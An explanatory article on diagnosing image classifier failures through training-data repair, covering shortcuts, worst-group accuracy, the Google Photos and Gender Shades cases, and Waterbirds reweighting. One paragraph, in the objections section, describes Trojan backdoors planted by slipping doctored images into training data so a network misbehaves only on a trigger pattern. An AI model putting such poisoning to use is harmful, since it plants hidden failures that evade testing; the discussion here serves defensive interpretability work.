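# Diagnosing and fixing image classifier failures by changing the training dataset

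## How a classifier learns from its data, and the case for repairing the data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as cat or dog, or healthy lung or pneumonia. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using a training set, which is a collection of photographs that people have already labelled.

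A classifier learns from its training photographs, so they are an obvious place to look when it goes wrong. An engineer who finds the cause there can change the photographs and train again, which is called dataset repair. The argument for dataset repair is that simple failures are easier to explain and fix this way than by studying the network. How widely this argument applies depends on whether the causes of failures are concentrated or diffuse. A concentrated cause lies in a few images or in one describable property of the collection, such as wolves that always stand on snow. A diffuse cause is spread across thousands of images that each contribute a little, so changing any one of them barely matters.

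### Training and testing

Training starts from random weights. For each photograph $x_i$ the network outputs a probability for every category, and a loss function turns that output into one number, larger when the output is worse. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label $y_i$. A network that gave the right label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1; one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Over $n$ images the procedure tries to minimize the average,

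$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. It computes how $L$ would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss formula contains nothing specific to wolves or lungs, so any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether it belongs to the animal or to the ground under it. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but not where people use the classifier.

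To check that a network has not merely memorized its examples, engineers hold back some labelled images, called the test set, and measure accuracy on them. This detects memorization well but often misses shortcuts, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images. If every wolf in the collection stands on snow, so does every wolf in the test set. Shortcuts cause errors later, when the images in use differ from the training images, a difference called distribution shift. A 2024 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a model trained on images of Cambridge that starts to fail when the season changes and there is snow on the ground.

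### What an average hides

Suppose that 95% of the test images are of a common kind, on which a classifier reaches 98% accuracy, and 5% are of a rarer kind, on which it reaches 50%. The overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.956.$$

The classifier is 95.6% accurate overall but wrong on half the images of the rarer kind. A subgroup is a set of images that share a describable property, such as the rarer kind here. A classifier's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, which here is 50%.

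The average is also a poor guide to whether a repair worked. Suppose an engineer changes the training set, and accuracy rises from 50% to 90% on the rarer kind of image but falls from 98% to 96% on the common kind. Overall accuracy barely changes, from 95.6% to 95.7%, because the small drop affects many more images and nearly cancels the large gain.

Measuring the subgroup separately also has limits. A test set of 1,000 images holds only 50 of the rarer kind, so a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Someone also has to think of the subgroup before it can be measured, and some failures don't involve a subgroup at all. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues found that high-scoring networks on popular benchmarks stayed accurate even when the features that a person would consider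 meaningful were missing from the image. Because the answers were right, no breakdown of the accuracy figures would have revealed the problem.

### Ways to change a dataset

Most repairs correspond to a change in some part of the loss. Give each image its own weight $w_i$, so that the procedure minimizes $\sum_i w_i \cdot \left(-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right)$. Then an engineer can

- add images, which adds terms to the sum. The new images may be fresh photographs or synthetic ones, made or edited by an image generator;
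- remove images, which sets their $w_i$ to zero;
- reweight images, raising $w_i$ for a rare subgroup so that errors there cost more;
- relabel images, which corrects $y_i$;
- alter the images themselves, for instance by replacing the background or randomly changing the brightness, which changes $x_i$.

After changing the dataset in any of these ways, the engineer trains the classifier again, either from random weights or by fine-tuning (training the existing network further on a smaller set of images).

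One kind of change to a dataset often cannot substitute for another. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) used domain experts to check the wildlife photographs in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that a high share were mislabelled. Relabelling cannot fix many of these photographs, because the species they show belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. They have to be replaced with new images, which in some classes means replacing most of the photographs.

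"We fixed it" can also mean several things. An engineer may have made a diagnosis, which means naming a cause precisely enough to predict which change would remove the failure. They may have removed the failure, which only a measurement on suitable new images can establish. Or they may have shown that nothing else broke, which requires measuring everything else the classifier is supposed to do. These don't always happen together. Adding a large batch of new photographs can remove a failure that nobody ever explained, and an engineer can explain a failure correctly without anyone repairing it.

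### The insects and the tanks

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, gave an unusually clear example of a simple failure from his own work on insect recognition. Such work was meant to automate the surveys of small arthropods in streams and soil that biologists use to track biodiversity, according to Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science*. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Dietterich's account of what went wrong.

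The project covered 54 classes of insects. The identified specimens were kept in vials, in boxes sorted by class. Dietterich hired students to photograph them, and the students worked through one box, and therefore one class, at a time. The insects lay in alcohol, and the bubbles that formed in it differed from day to day. The resulting classifier was, in Dietterich's words, "surprisingly good". Then a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influence the output, showed that the classifier was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

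Each class was photographed in its own session, and each session had its own bubbles. The bubbles therefore predicted the label, and relying on them reduced the loss. They may well have been easier to tell apart than 54 kinds of insect. A test set split off from the same photographs would have contained the same bubbles, so testing would have exposed the failure only if the students had photographed some of the insects again on another day.

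Dietterich's lesson was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had shuffled the vials first, any given pattern of bubbles would have occurred with all the classes alike, and using it would no longer have lowered the loss. The same goes for the lighting, the camera position and anything else that drifted over the weeks. The main advantage of randomizing is that it works without a diagnosis. But it requires control over how the photographs are taken, which an engineer who downloads a million images from the web doesn't have. Dietterich's account also reports no retrained classifier, so it is evidence that a cause of this type can be identified, but not that the repair works.

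What Dietterich called "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)" comes from a story that has circulated among AI researchers for decades. An army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs held back from training but fails on new ones. Eventually someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

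Branwen collected versions of this story going back to 1992 and found that almost every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The clouds appear with the tanks in some versions and with the empty woods in others, and in one the two rolls of film had been developed differently. No version leads back to a primary source. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in a 2013 email that, after a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, he had stood up and suggested that the network being presented had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Apparently nobody ever showed that it had. Branwen thinks the talk probably described work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall on aerial photographs of tanks. Their group had already written about a filter that removes absolute brightness. Kanal remembered the method working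 well enough that the Army classified the final reports, which would explain why no rebuttal appeared.

The wolves on snow have a similar history. Ribeiro and colleagues trained that classifier badly on purpose in 2016 to test whether an explanation tool called LIME would help people notice the problem, though people retell the case as an accident. LIME did help, and almost all of the subjects identified the snow after seeing its explanations.

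The false tank story and the true insect story are similar, but they differ in how the cause is discovered. In the tank story, somebody sees it by looking through the photographs. In Dietterich's lab, the bubbles were in plain view and people handled the photographs daily, yet it took a tool that examines the network's behaviour to find them. Branwen points out that engineers now routinely normalize brightness and randomly lighten or darken training images, which makes average brightness hard to exploit. These precautions would not have helped in Dietterich's lab, because a bubble's edges and shape survive changes in brightness.

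### Alice and Bob

The best-known short argument for repairing data is in *EIS II*, a post in Stephen Casper's series on interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs, in terms people can follow. Casper begins with a real event from 2015, when users found that a Google image system often labelled Black people as gorillas. He then imagines two researchers who try to address the problem.

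Alice is a brilliant interpretability researcher. She finds neurons and weights that seem to handle human and gorilla faces, develops a detailed hypothesis about them, and publishes it with five types of evidence. Another researcher then edits the network as her hypothesis suggests, but the edited network classifies many gorillas as humans, which shows that the hypothesis was imperfect. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training set, notices a striking lack of Black people, and suggests making the data more representative and retraining. This mostly fixes the problem, without side effects. Casper, citing the philosopher Maya Krishnan, says that the training data in the real case had the same gap.

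As an argument, the parable comes to something like this:

1. What the engineer wants is a classifier that no longer makes this mistake. Understanding the network is valuable only so far as it helps with that.
2. The mistake comes from a property of the training set, and a person can see that property by looking.
3. Looking at the data is cheaper than working out the network's internal mechanism, and leaves less room for a subtly wrong theory.
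4. Training again on better data removes the mistake and leaves everything else intact, whereas an edit based on an imperfect theory may move the errors elsewhere.
5. So for mistakes of this kind the engineer should start with the data, and should not favour a method because it is sophisticated.

Casper's conclusion is mainly about step 1. He wants people to judge all methods by the same standard, whether they involve neurons, test sets or a quick look at the data. He acknowledges that complex approaches will sometimes be necessary.

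The philosophical support for the first premise comes from Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which disputes the common view that machine learning has a "black box problem" that interpretability must solve. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature provides it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing the paper, reports a related point, that the chain of causes inside a network does not justify its output, just as an account of a person's firing neurons would not explain why the person gave a certain answer. Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. There are often other ways to achieve those ends, and she holds that a fixation on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space".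 She does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept.

The ends-and-means argument seems to justify Bob in skipping the network, but whether he will succeed is an empirical question, and the parable stipulates the outcome. A commenter under Casper's post noted that the system Google actually deployed, at least as of 2018, labelled nothing as a gorilla.

Bob can succeed only if the cause is visible in the data. The scarcity of Black faces is visible to someone who already suspects it, as Bob did because the complaint named the group. If users had reported only that "some people's photos get odd labels", he would have had a large pile of images and no idea what to count. Even a visible cause can be missed, as Dietterich's bubbles were.

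To retrain the classifier, Bob also needs access to the training set, enough computing power to train on it, and a supply of the missing photographs. Google had all three, but a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have any of them.

Bob also needs to be able to measure whether the repair worked. Showing that it "mostly fixes the problem without side effects" requires two measurements, one on enough photographs of Black people for a reliable result and one on everything else. If the old test set was as unrepresentative as the old training set, which seems likely when both come from one source, Bob has to repair the test set too before he can tell whether he has fixed the classifier.

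Alice's prospects are also an empirical question, and experts disagree about them. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that years of effort on her kind of work had failed to give insight into AI behaviour, and noted that Google DeepMind researchers had just given their leading approach lower priority. A few months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories was rising fast.

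### Objections

Some critics think that Bob would miss problems if he gave up on interpretability. *Machine learning in medicine* warns that biases in datasets "might remain undetected if interpretability is not pursued". Its example is a healthcare insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans a year, that Obermeyer and colleagues found to be significantly biased against Black patients. But Obermeyer's team found the bias without seeing inside the algorithm, by using large and detailed records of what it did, though the paper is probably right that seeing inside would have made their work easier.

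The insect photographs are a better case for the critics. There the diagnosis came from something closer to Alice's toolbox and the remedy from Bob's. But the diagnostic tool, a heatmap, was crude. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, observes that such heatmaps show which areas matter to the output but not why. A highlighted shovel might matter for its colour, its shape or some combination that no one has a word for. Location was enough to identify the problem with the bubbles, because the highlighted area lay outside the insect. If the heatmap had highlighted the insect itself, Dietterich would have learned very little about whether the classifier was using the right parts of it.

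Branwen grants that biased data causes failures but doubts that these are the failures to worry about, partly because dataset bias may limit itself. Branwen argues that when a deployed system makes errors because of its data, it also produces new counterexamples for its next round of training. The earlier arithmetic partly supports this. The rarer kind made up 5% of the images but accounts for 2.5 of every 4.4 errors, or 57%. If engineers collect the errors and train on them, the neglected subgroup's share of the new examples will be more than ten times its share of the original images. But this requires someone to notice each error and supply the right label. Insects photographed the following summer would have exposed the bubble classifier within days, but a wrong diagnosis may never be discovered if the patient doesn't return.

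Branwen's greater worry concerns failures with other causes. Some are inscrutable, like adversarial examples, images that someone has altered specifically to fool a network. Others come from a wrong objective, and no amount of additional data will mend those. The standard loss function, for instance, has no notion that some mistakes are worse than others. Branwen suggests that this may have contributed to the Google case. Suppose a network gives an image probability $p$ of showing a gorilla and $1-p$ of showing a person. If both mistakes are equally bad, "gorilla" is the better answer whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. If calling a person a gorilla is $c$ times as bad as the reverse, "gorilla" is the better answer only when

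$$p > \frac{c}{1+c},$$

which for $c = 100$ means above 0.99. More photographs of Black people would make $p$ more accurate, and they would leave the threshold where it was.

This is a gap in Bob's method, but a narrower one than Branwen suggests. Reweighting is a dataset repair, and in the ideal case, giving every photograph of a person 100 times the weight of a photograph of a gorilla has the same effect as raising the threshold to about 0.99. But the number 100 can't be learned from the data. Someone has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, and before 2015 that question may not have occurred to anyone.

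Casper also objects to Bob's approach. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, he said that passing a test set does not mean a network is doing well, and that relying on such tests can reinforce the biases in a dataset. He was more concerned about bad behaviour that only very unusual inputs trigger. An attacker can plant such behaviour, called a Trojan, by slipping doctored images into the training set, so that the network behaves normally until a particular pattern appears. If the pattern turns up by chance in one photograph in a million, a test set of 50,000 has a 95% chance of not containing it. Bob would then have no failure to investigate and no reason to search the training data, even though the cause is there. Casper counts interpretability among a small set of approaches that might work for problems like these, so Alice's approach may still be useful.

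## Google Photos and commercial face analysis

The parable of Alice and Bob is based on a mistake made by Google Photos, an app that labels people's pictures so that they can search them. Google released the app in May 2015. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend as "gorillas". He asked Google on Twitter what kind of sample images could have led to that. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied that it was "100% not OK", and his team issued a fix within hours. According to Refinery29's *Google Sparks Outrage With Offensive, Racist Tags* (2015), the app then stopped labelling the two friends as gorillas but did not label them as people either.

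There is no public record of Google successfully retraining its classifier as Bob did. Instead, Google removed a word from its app and kept it out for at least eight years. Three other companies provide a fairer test of Bob's approach, because outside researchers measured their gender classifiers before and after an update.

### What Google did

The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes Zunger promising two kinds of longer-term fix. One was "linguistics", meaning words to be careful about in photos of people. The other was image recognition itself, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. A list of sensitive words restricts what the app may display without changing the classifier. Better recognition would require changing the classifier, perhaps with new training data, though Zunger did not say how.

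WIRED later checked what had become of these plans by searching a photo library full of animals. Trusted Reviews' *Google’s fix for its ‘racist’ Photos app couldn’t be clunkier* summarized the results in January 2018. The app returned nothing for "gorilla" or "monkey", but it found some kinds of monkey when the search left out the word "monkey". Google had evidently blocked words, since the classifier could still recognize monkeys, and a company spokesperson confirmed that it had removed some terms. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white pictures.

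The New York Times tested Google Photos again in 2023, using 44 images. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* reports that the app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesperson said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had a similar gap, returning results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in a picture, such as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

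Google Photos search has changed since the 2023 test, so that result may no longer hold. In 2024, Google's post *Ask Photos* announced that users would be able to ask questions about their photo library through Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026) describes the feature in use. Nobody appears to have published a newer test with pictures of gorillas.

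### What caused the mistake

Most retellings blame a shortage of Black people in the training set. PetaPixel attributes this explanation to Google without giving a source, and the statements that news outlets quoted in 2015 do not include it. Refinery29 reported at the time that the algorithm had trouble with partly hidden faces, and that different skin tones and lighting call for different processing. IBTimes UK's *Google racist blunder* also quotes Zunger as saying that the app used to tag people of all races as dogs "for similar reasons".

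He gave a fuller account in 2017, after he had left Google. He wrote that the training data had covered people of many races, unlike the data behind an earlier HP webcam, whose makers had used only white faces. The Google system had also labelled white people as dogs and seals. He partly blamed photography, because the usual standards for a good image still favour white faces.

If Zunger is right, Bob might have looked through the training set and found no striking gap. But Zunger had helped to run the product, and he gave no counts. A training set can include people of every race and still be badly unbalanced, for example if only 3% of the faces are Black. He also didn't say how often each mistake occurred, so we can't tell whether the app confused Black people with animals more often than white people.

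The journalist Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, suggests other possible causes of this famous mistake. The people who labelled the training images may have used racist tropes, or the engineers may not have optimized for fairness. He thinks nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit, which seems correct, so the mistake has no public diagnosis.

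Outsiders can still show that skin colour affects a classifier's output, even if they can't show why. Kayser-Bril and his colleagues at AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group in Berlin, fed cartoon characters to Google Vision, Google's image-labelling service for developers. In most cases, laying a dark tint over a character's skin changed the label from human to animal. The tint must have caused the new label because nothing else in the picture had changed, although a tinted cartoon is very different from a photograph of a person.

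AlgorithmWatch had already run a similar test with a photograph of a hand holding an infrared thermometer. Google Vision returned "gun" when the hand had dark skin and "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay. Kayser-Bril, in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, notes that most such systems had very few hand-held thermometers in their training sets. The classifier had few examples of the object itself to learn from, which may be why the colour of the hand could change the label. Someone who started with Bob's question, "are there enough Black people in the training set?", could easily have missed the shortage of thermometers. Google responded by displaying the "gun" label only when the software is highly certain, so this fix, too, involved no announced change to the data.

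### Why better photographs might not have been enough

Suppose Google had followed Bob's advice and it had worked extremely well. Users upload over 6 billion photos a day, according to Google's 2024 figure. If the retrained classifier made this insulting mistake on one photo in 10 million, it would still make it 600 times a day. Many uploads show no people, but even if only one in a hundred were at risk, the mistake would happen six times a day, and a single tweet was enough to cause a scandal in 2015.

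Google would also have had trouble confirming that the error rate was so low. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ independent test photographs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% only when

$$n > \frac{3}{p}, \text{ approximately.}$$

Showing that the error rate is as low as one in 10 million requires 30 million test photographs of the right kind with no mistakes. A few thousand are enough for Bob to show that he "mostly" fixed the problem.

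More data also usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose every tenfold increase in relevant photographs halves the error rate. Going from one error in 10,000 to one in 10 million is a thousandfold improvement, or about ten halvings, so it would take ten tenfold increases, or ten billion times as many photographs.

Google's stated reason for the block amounts to a comparison of costs and benefits. Let $G$ be the number of photographs per day that the label correctly helps someone find, $b$ the benefit of each, $E$ the number of people who wrongly receive the label, and $h$ the harm to each. Keeping the label is worthwhile only if

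$$G\,b > E\,h.$$

If the label helps with 100,000 pictures of gorillas a day, which is probably generous, and $E$ is 600, then the label is worth keeping only if one wrong label does less than 167 times as much harm as one correct label does good. Hardly anyone would put the ratio that low. Better data reduces $E$ and could in principle make the label worth keeping, but Google would have to spend a lot of money for the small benefit of letting people search their albums for apes. The block therefore doesn't show that a data repair failed. Google may have tried one and found the remaining errors too harmful, or it may never have tried.

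Whether the unequal harm from different errors is a problem with the data or with the loss function depends on the probabilities that the classifier assigned, which only Google knows. If it gave Alciné's pictures a 0.55 probability of showing a gorilla, and about 55% of comparable pictures with that score do show gorillas, then the probabilities were sound and the threshold for showing the label was too low. More data would not have changed that threshold. If the classifier gave the pictures 0.99, then the probability was badly wrong, and even a threshold of 0.99 would not have stopped the label. In that case, the training dataset might have needed more photographs of Black people.

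The training set may also have had the wrong proportion of gorillas to people. Collections that cover many categories often hold similar numbers of each, whereas gorillas are very rare in family albums. If the pictures within each category look alike in both places, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds from training} \times \frac{\text{gorillas per person in use}}{\text{gorillas per person in training}}.$$

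Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of gorillas and people, but users' albums contain one gorilla for every 100,000 people. When the classifier scores a picture at 99 to 1 in favour of a gorilla, the actual odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a person. The fault is in the training data, but an engineer can correct the odds with arithmetic, without new photographs.

The app's confusion of people with dogs is the best evidence that part of the problem lies outside the images. By Zunger's account, the app confused people with dogs and with gorillas for similar reasons, but only the gorilla labels caused an outcry, because racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries. That history isn't in the pixels or the labels, so someone has to supply it. Kayser-Bril goes further and argues that such a label isn't a bug anyone can "fix", since it continues over two centuries of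 institutional racism. But that history explains why the label does so much harm, not whether engineers can prevent it.

### Gender Shades

Unlike the Google case, commercial face analysis has published measurements from before and after a repair. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that label a photographed face "male" or "female".

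Buolamwini and Gebru began by building a new test set. Some standard collections of faces were up to 94.6% lighter-skinned, and some were up to 77.4% male, so a service could score well on them while failing badly on darker-skinned women. The new set contained photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries; 46.4% of the people in it had darker skin and 44.6% were women. The researchers graded skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and counted the top three grades as darker.

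All three services did worst on darker-skinned women. MIT News reported error rates of 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% for this group. No service had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. For women with the darkest skin, two of the services were wrong more than 46% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each service misclassified.

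| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

These large improvements did not make the services less accurate for the groups they had already classified well. The error on lighter-skinned men stayed close to zero. But darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate for every service, and IBM's service still misclassified about one in six of them.

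The results also bear on the claim that dark skin is harder to photograph. The trade publication Biometric Update reported Buolamwini's view that the improvements rule out physics as the core of the problem. Her argument is good because the image files were the same both times, yet Face++ went from misclassifying a third of the darker-skinned women to misclassifying one in 25. Software can't recover detail that isn't in a file, so the files must already have contained most of the information Face++ needed, even if cameras record less detail on darker skin.

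### Whether better data deserves the credit

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded and revised its training and test sets, started collecting new images with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM said that its new service used broader training data and had better recognition capabilities. Both companies therefore changed the data and the classifier together. Neither published results for its old classifier trained on the new data, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

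An alternative explanation is that the companies trained on the test photographs. Raji and Buolamwini had not shared the photographs with any company, so no company could have trained on copies they supplied. But the original paper described the kind of photographs used, and official portraits of politicians are easy to find, so a company could have collected the same or similar ones itself.

Measured error could also have fallen because the scoring left out any face that a service failed to detect. If a service got 35 out of 100 women wrong, and an update made it return no answer for 30 of those 35, its measured error would fall from 35% to about 7% (5 of 70), although it would be no better at telling women from men. There is no evidence that any of the companies did this, but nobody could tell from the error rate alone.

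The companies could also have changed the loss function, so a smaller gap between groups does not prove that the training set improved. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that a combination of training methods substantially narrowed the gaps between groups defined by age, race and gender while keeping overall accuracy competitive. One of the methods adds a penalty to the loss when the classifier's error rates differ between groups.

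Better data still seems likely to have caused much of the improvement. Microsoft and IBM both cited it, and errors fell most for the people whom the older face datasets lacked. This supports Bob, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from the data.

Amazon and Kairos are the nearest thing to a control group. In 2018, Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was close to the rates IBM and Face++ had before the first audit. This suggests that public embarrassment contributed more to the repairs than an industry-wide move to better data, which should have improved Amazon's and Kairos's services too. However, nobody had tested either service in 2017, so both may have had even higher error rates then.

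Later events fit this reading. After the re-audit named Amazon, the company also released a new version and cited improvements. *Saving Face* (2020) then tested Clarifai, which no one had publicly audited for gender classification, and found notably larger disparities between groups than at its competitors. The audit also covered other tasks, such as estimating age and detecting smiles, and Amazon and Microsoft were most accurate on gender, the task for which auditors had publicly criticized them. They may have fixed only what outsiders were measuring, but choosing between two answers is also easier than guessing an age, so this is weak evidence.

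### Newer tests of face analysis

Auditors have had a better benchmark since November 2025, when Sony AI released FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories, who consented and were paid. Detailed annotations of the people and the conditions of each photograph let testers look for the cause of a gap in accuracy between groups as well as measure its size. Sony's researchers traced some models' lower accuracy on people who use "she/her" pronouns to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. An engineer who knows this can collect photographs with more varied hairstyles instead of just collecting more photographs of women.

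The largest tests come from NIST, the US standards institute, and concern face recognition. For a 2019 study of demographic effects, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from federal databases. In one-to-one comparisons, which check whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms produced false positives (matches between different people) 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms from Asian developers, however, had no such gap between Asian and white faces.

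That exception is some of the best evidence that training data matters in commercial systems, because developers in Asia probably train on more Asian faces. The evidence is still indirect, since NIST did not see the training sets and its researchers suggested the link to training data as a possibility to investigate.

False negatives, by contrast, depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary table dates from March 2025. If a system fails to recognize someone because the photograph is badly lit, better lighting at the camera may help more than adding many more training images. Zunger's remark about photographic standards is consistent with this.

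Accuracy has continued to improve. NIST slides tracking one Denver company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026 describe broad and durable gains, and warn of the risk of continuing to use old versions. Biometric Update's May 2026 article *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and gaps between groups were both falling among the newest age-estimation algorithms. Like Gender Shades, these tests measure the finished product, so they can't show how much of the progress came from training data.

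As in Google Photos, small error rates cause trouble in police face recognition, because police often compare one photograph with a large database. At a false positive rate of one in a million per comparison, a search through 10 million other people's faces returns ten wrong people on average. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed from mistaken matches. Police held one of the nine, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. A better training set might have prevented the bad match, but police could have avoided the arrest without one, because surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

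## Birds on the wrong background: a shortcut known in advance

Outsiders could not isolate the effect of better data on the commercial face classifiers, but researchers can do so with Waterbirds, a public dataset of about 12,000 bird pictures. Its makers deliberately built in a shortcut and recorded which images fit it and which don't. Engineers rarely have this information about a real dataset.

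Dataset repair works well under these conditions. Simple changes to how much each training image counts can raise accuracy on the worst group from about 60% to about 90%. The gains are much less reliable when nobody has labelled the groups or when the images contain a second shortcut.

### The dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and pasting them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both backgrounds.

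| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, on the 4,795 training images until it classified all of them correctly. Its average accuracy on the test set was 97.3%, but it got only 60.0% of the waterbirds on land right. This failure barely lowers the average because each group is weighted by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2%.

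### Why a perfect fit doesn't help

The network classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but did badly on new ones. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain this through memorization in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A large network can memorize an image using an accidental detail that no other image shares, so it can fit the training set in many ways. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training tends towards the ways that require memorizing the fewest images.

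A network that relies on the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly and has to memorize the other 240. If it relied on the bird instead, it would have to memorize every image in which the bird is hard to recognize, perhaps because it is small or half hidden. If that is one image in ten, it would have to memorize about 480, so relying on the background takes less memorization. What the network memorizes about the 240 exceptions doesn't help it classify new images.

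The 2020 paper proves a version of this for a simplified linear classifier. The input consists of one number that describes the bird, one that describes the background, and a very long list of random noise. The classifier can memorize an image by putting weight on that image's own pattern of noise. Training picks the weights $w$ with the smallest $\|w\|^2$ that still classify every training image correctly by some margin. The noise patterns of different images barely overlap, so each memorized image adds to $\|w\|^2$ separately. If the background is a much cleaner signal than the bird, then

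$$\|w_{\text{background}}\|^2 \le a + b\,n_{\min}, \qquad \|w_{\text{bird}}\|^2 \ge c\,n,$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of images that break the shortcut, $n$ is the number of all images, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. When $n_{\min}$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, the classifier that uses the background has the smaller weights, so training favours it.

The theorem covers an extreme case in which at most one image in 2,001 breaks the shortcut, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. But an experiment on Waterbirds gave a similar result. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained simple classifiers of many sizes on features from a fixed network, giving extra weight to the rare groups. The best classifier used only 90 features, too few to fit the training set, and misclassified 26.6% of its worst group. Every classifier large enough to fit all the training images misclassified at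 least 42.4% of its worst group.

### Reweighting and discarding images

The most obvious repair is to give each group the same total weight in the loss. With $n$ images in all and $n_g$ in group $g$, each image in the group gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{n}{4\,n_g}.$$

For Waterbirds this comes to

- 4,795 / (4 × 3,498) = 0.34 for landbirds on land,
- 4,795 / (4 × 184) = 6.5 for landbirds on water,
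- 4,795 / (4 × 56) = 21.4 for waterbirds on land,
- 4,795 / (4 × 1,057) = 1.13 for waterbirds on water.

Each group now contributes a quarter of the total weight, and one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be wrong on half of the weight, which is no better than guessing.

Reweighting works only if the network can't memorize the exceptions. Once the loss on an image is close to zero, multiplying it by 21.4 leaves it close to zero. A linear classifier large enough to fit every training image converges to the same solution with or without reweighting. Engineers therefore combine reweighting with regularization, which means anything that keeps a network from fitting its training set perfectly, such as adding a penalty for large parameters to the loss or stopping training early.

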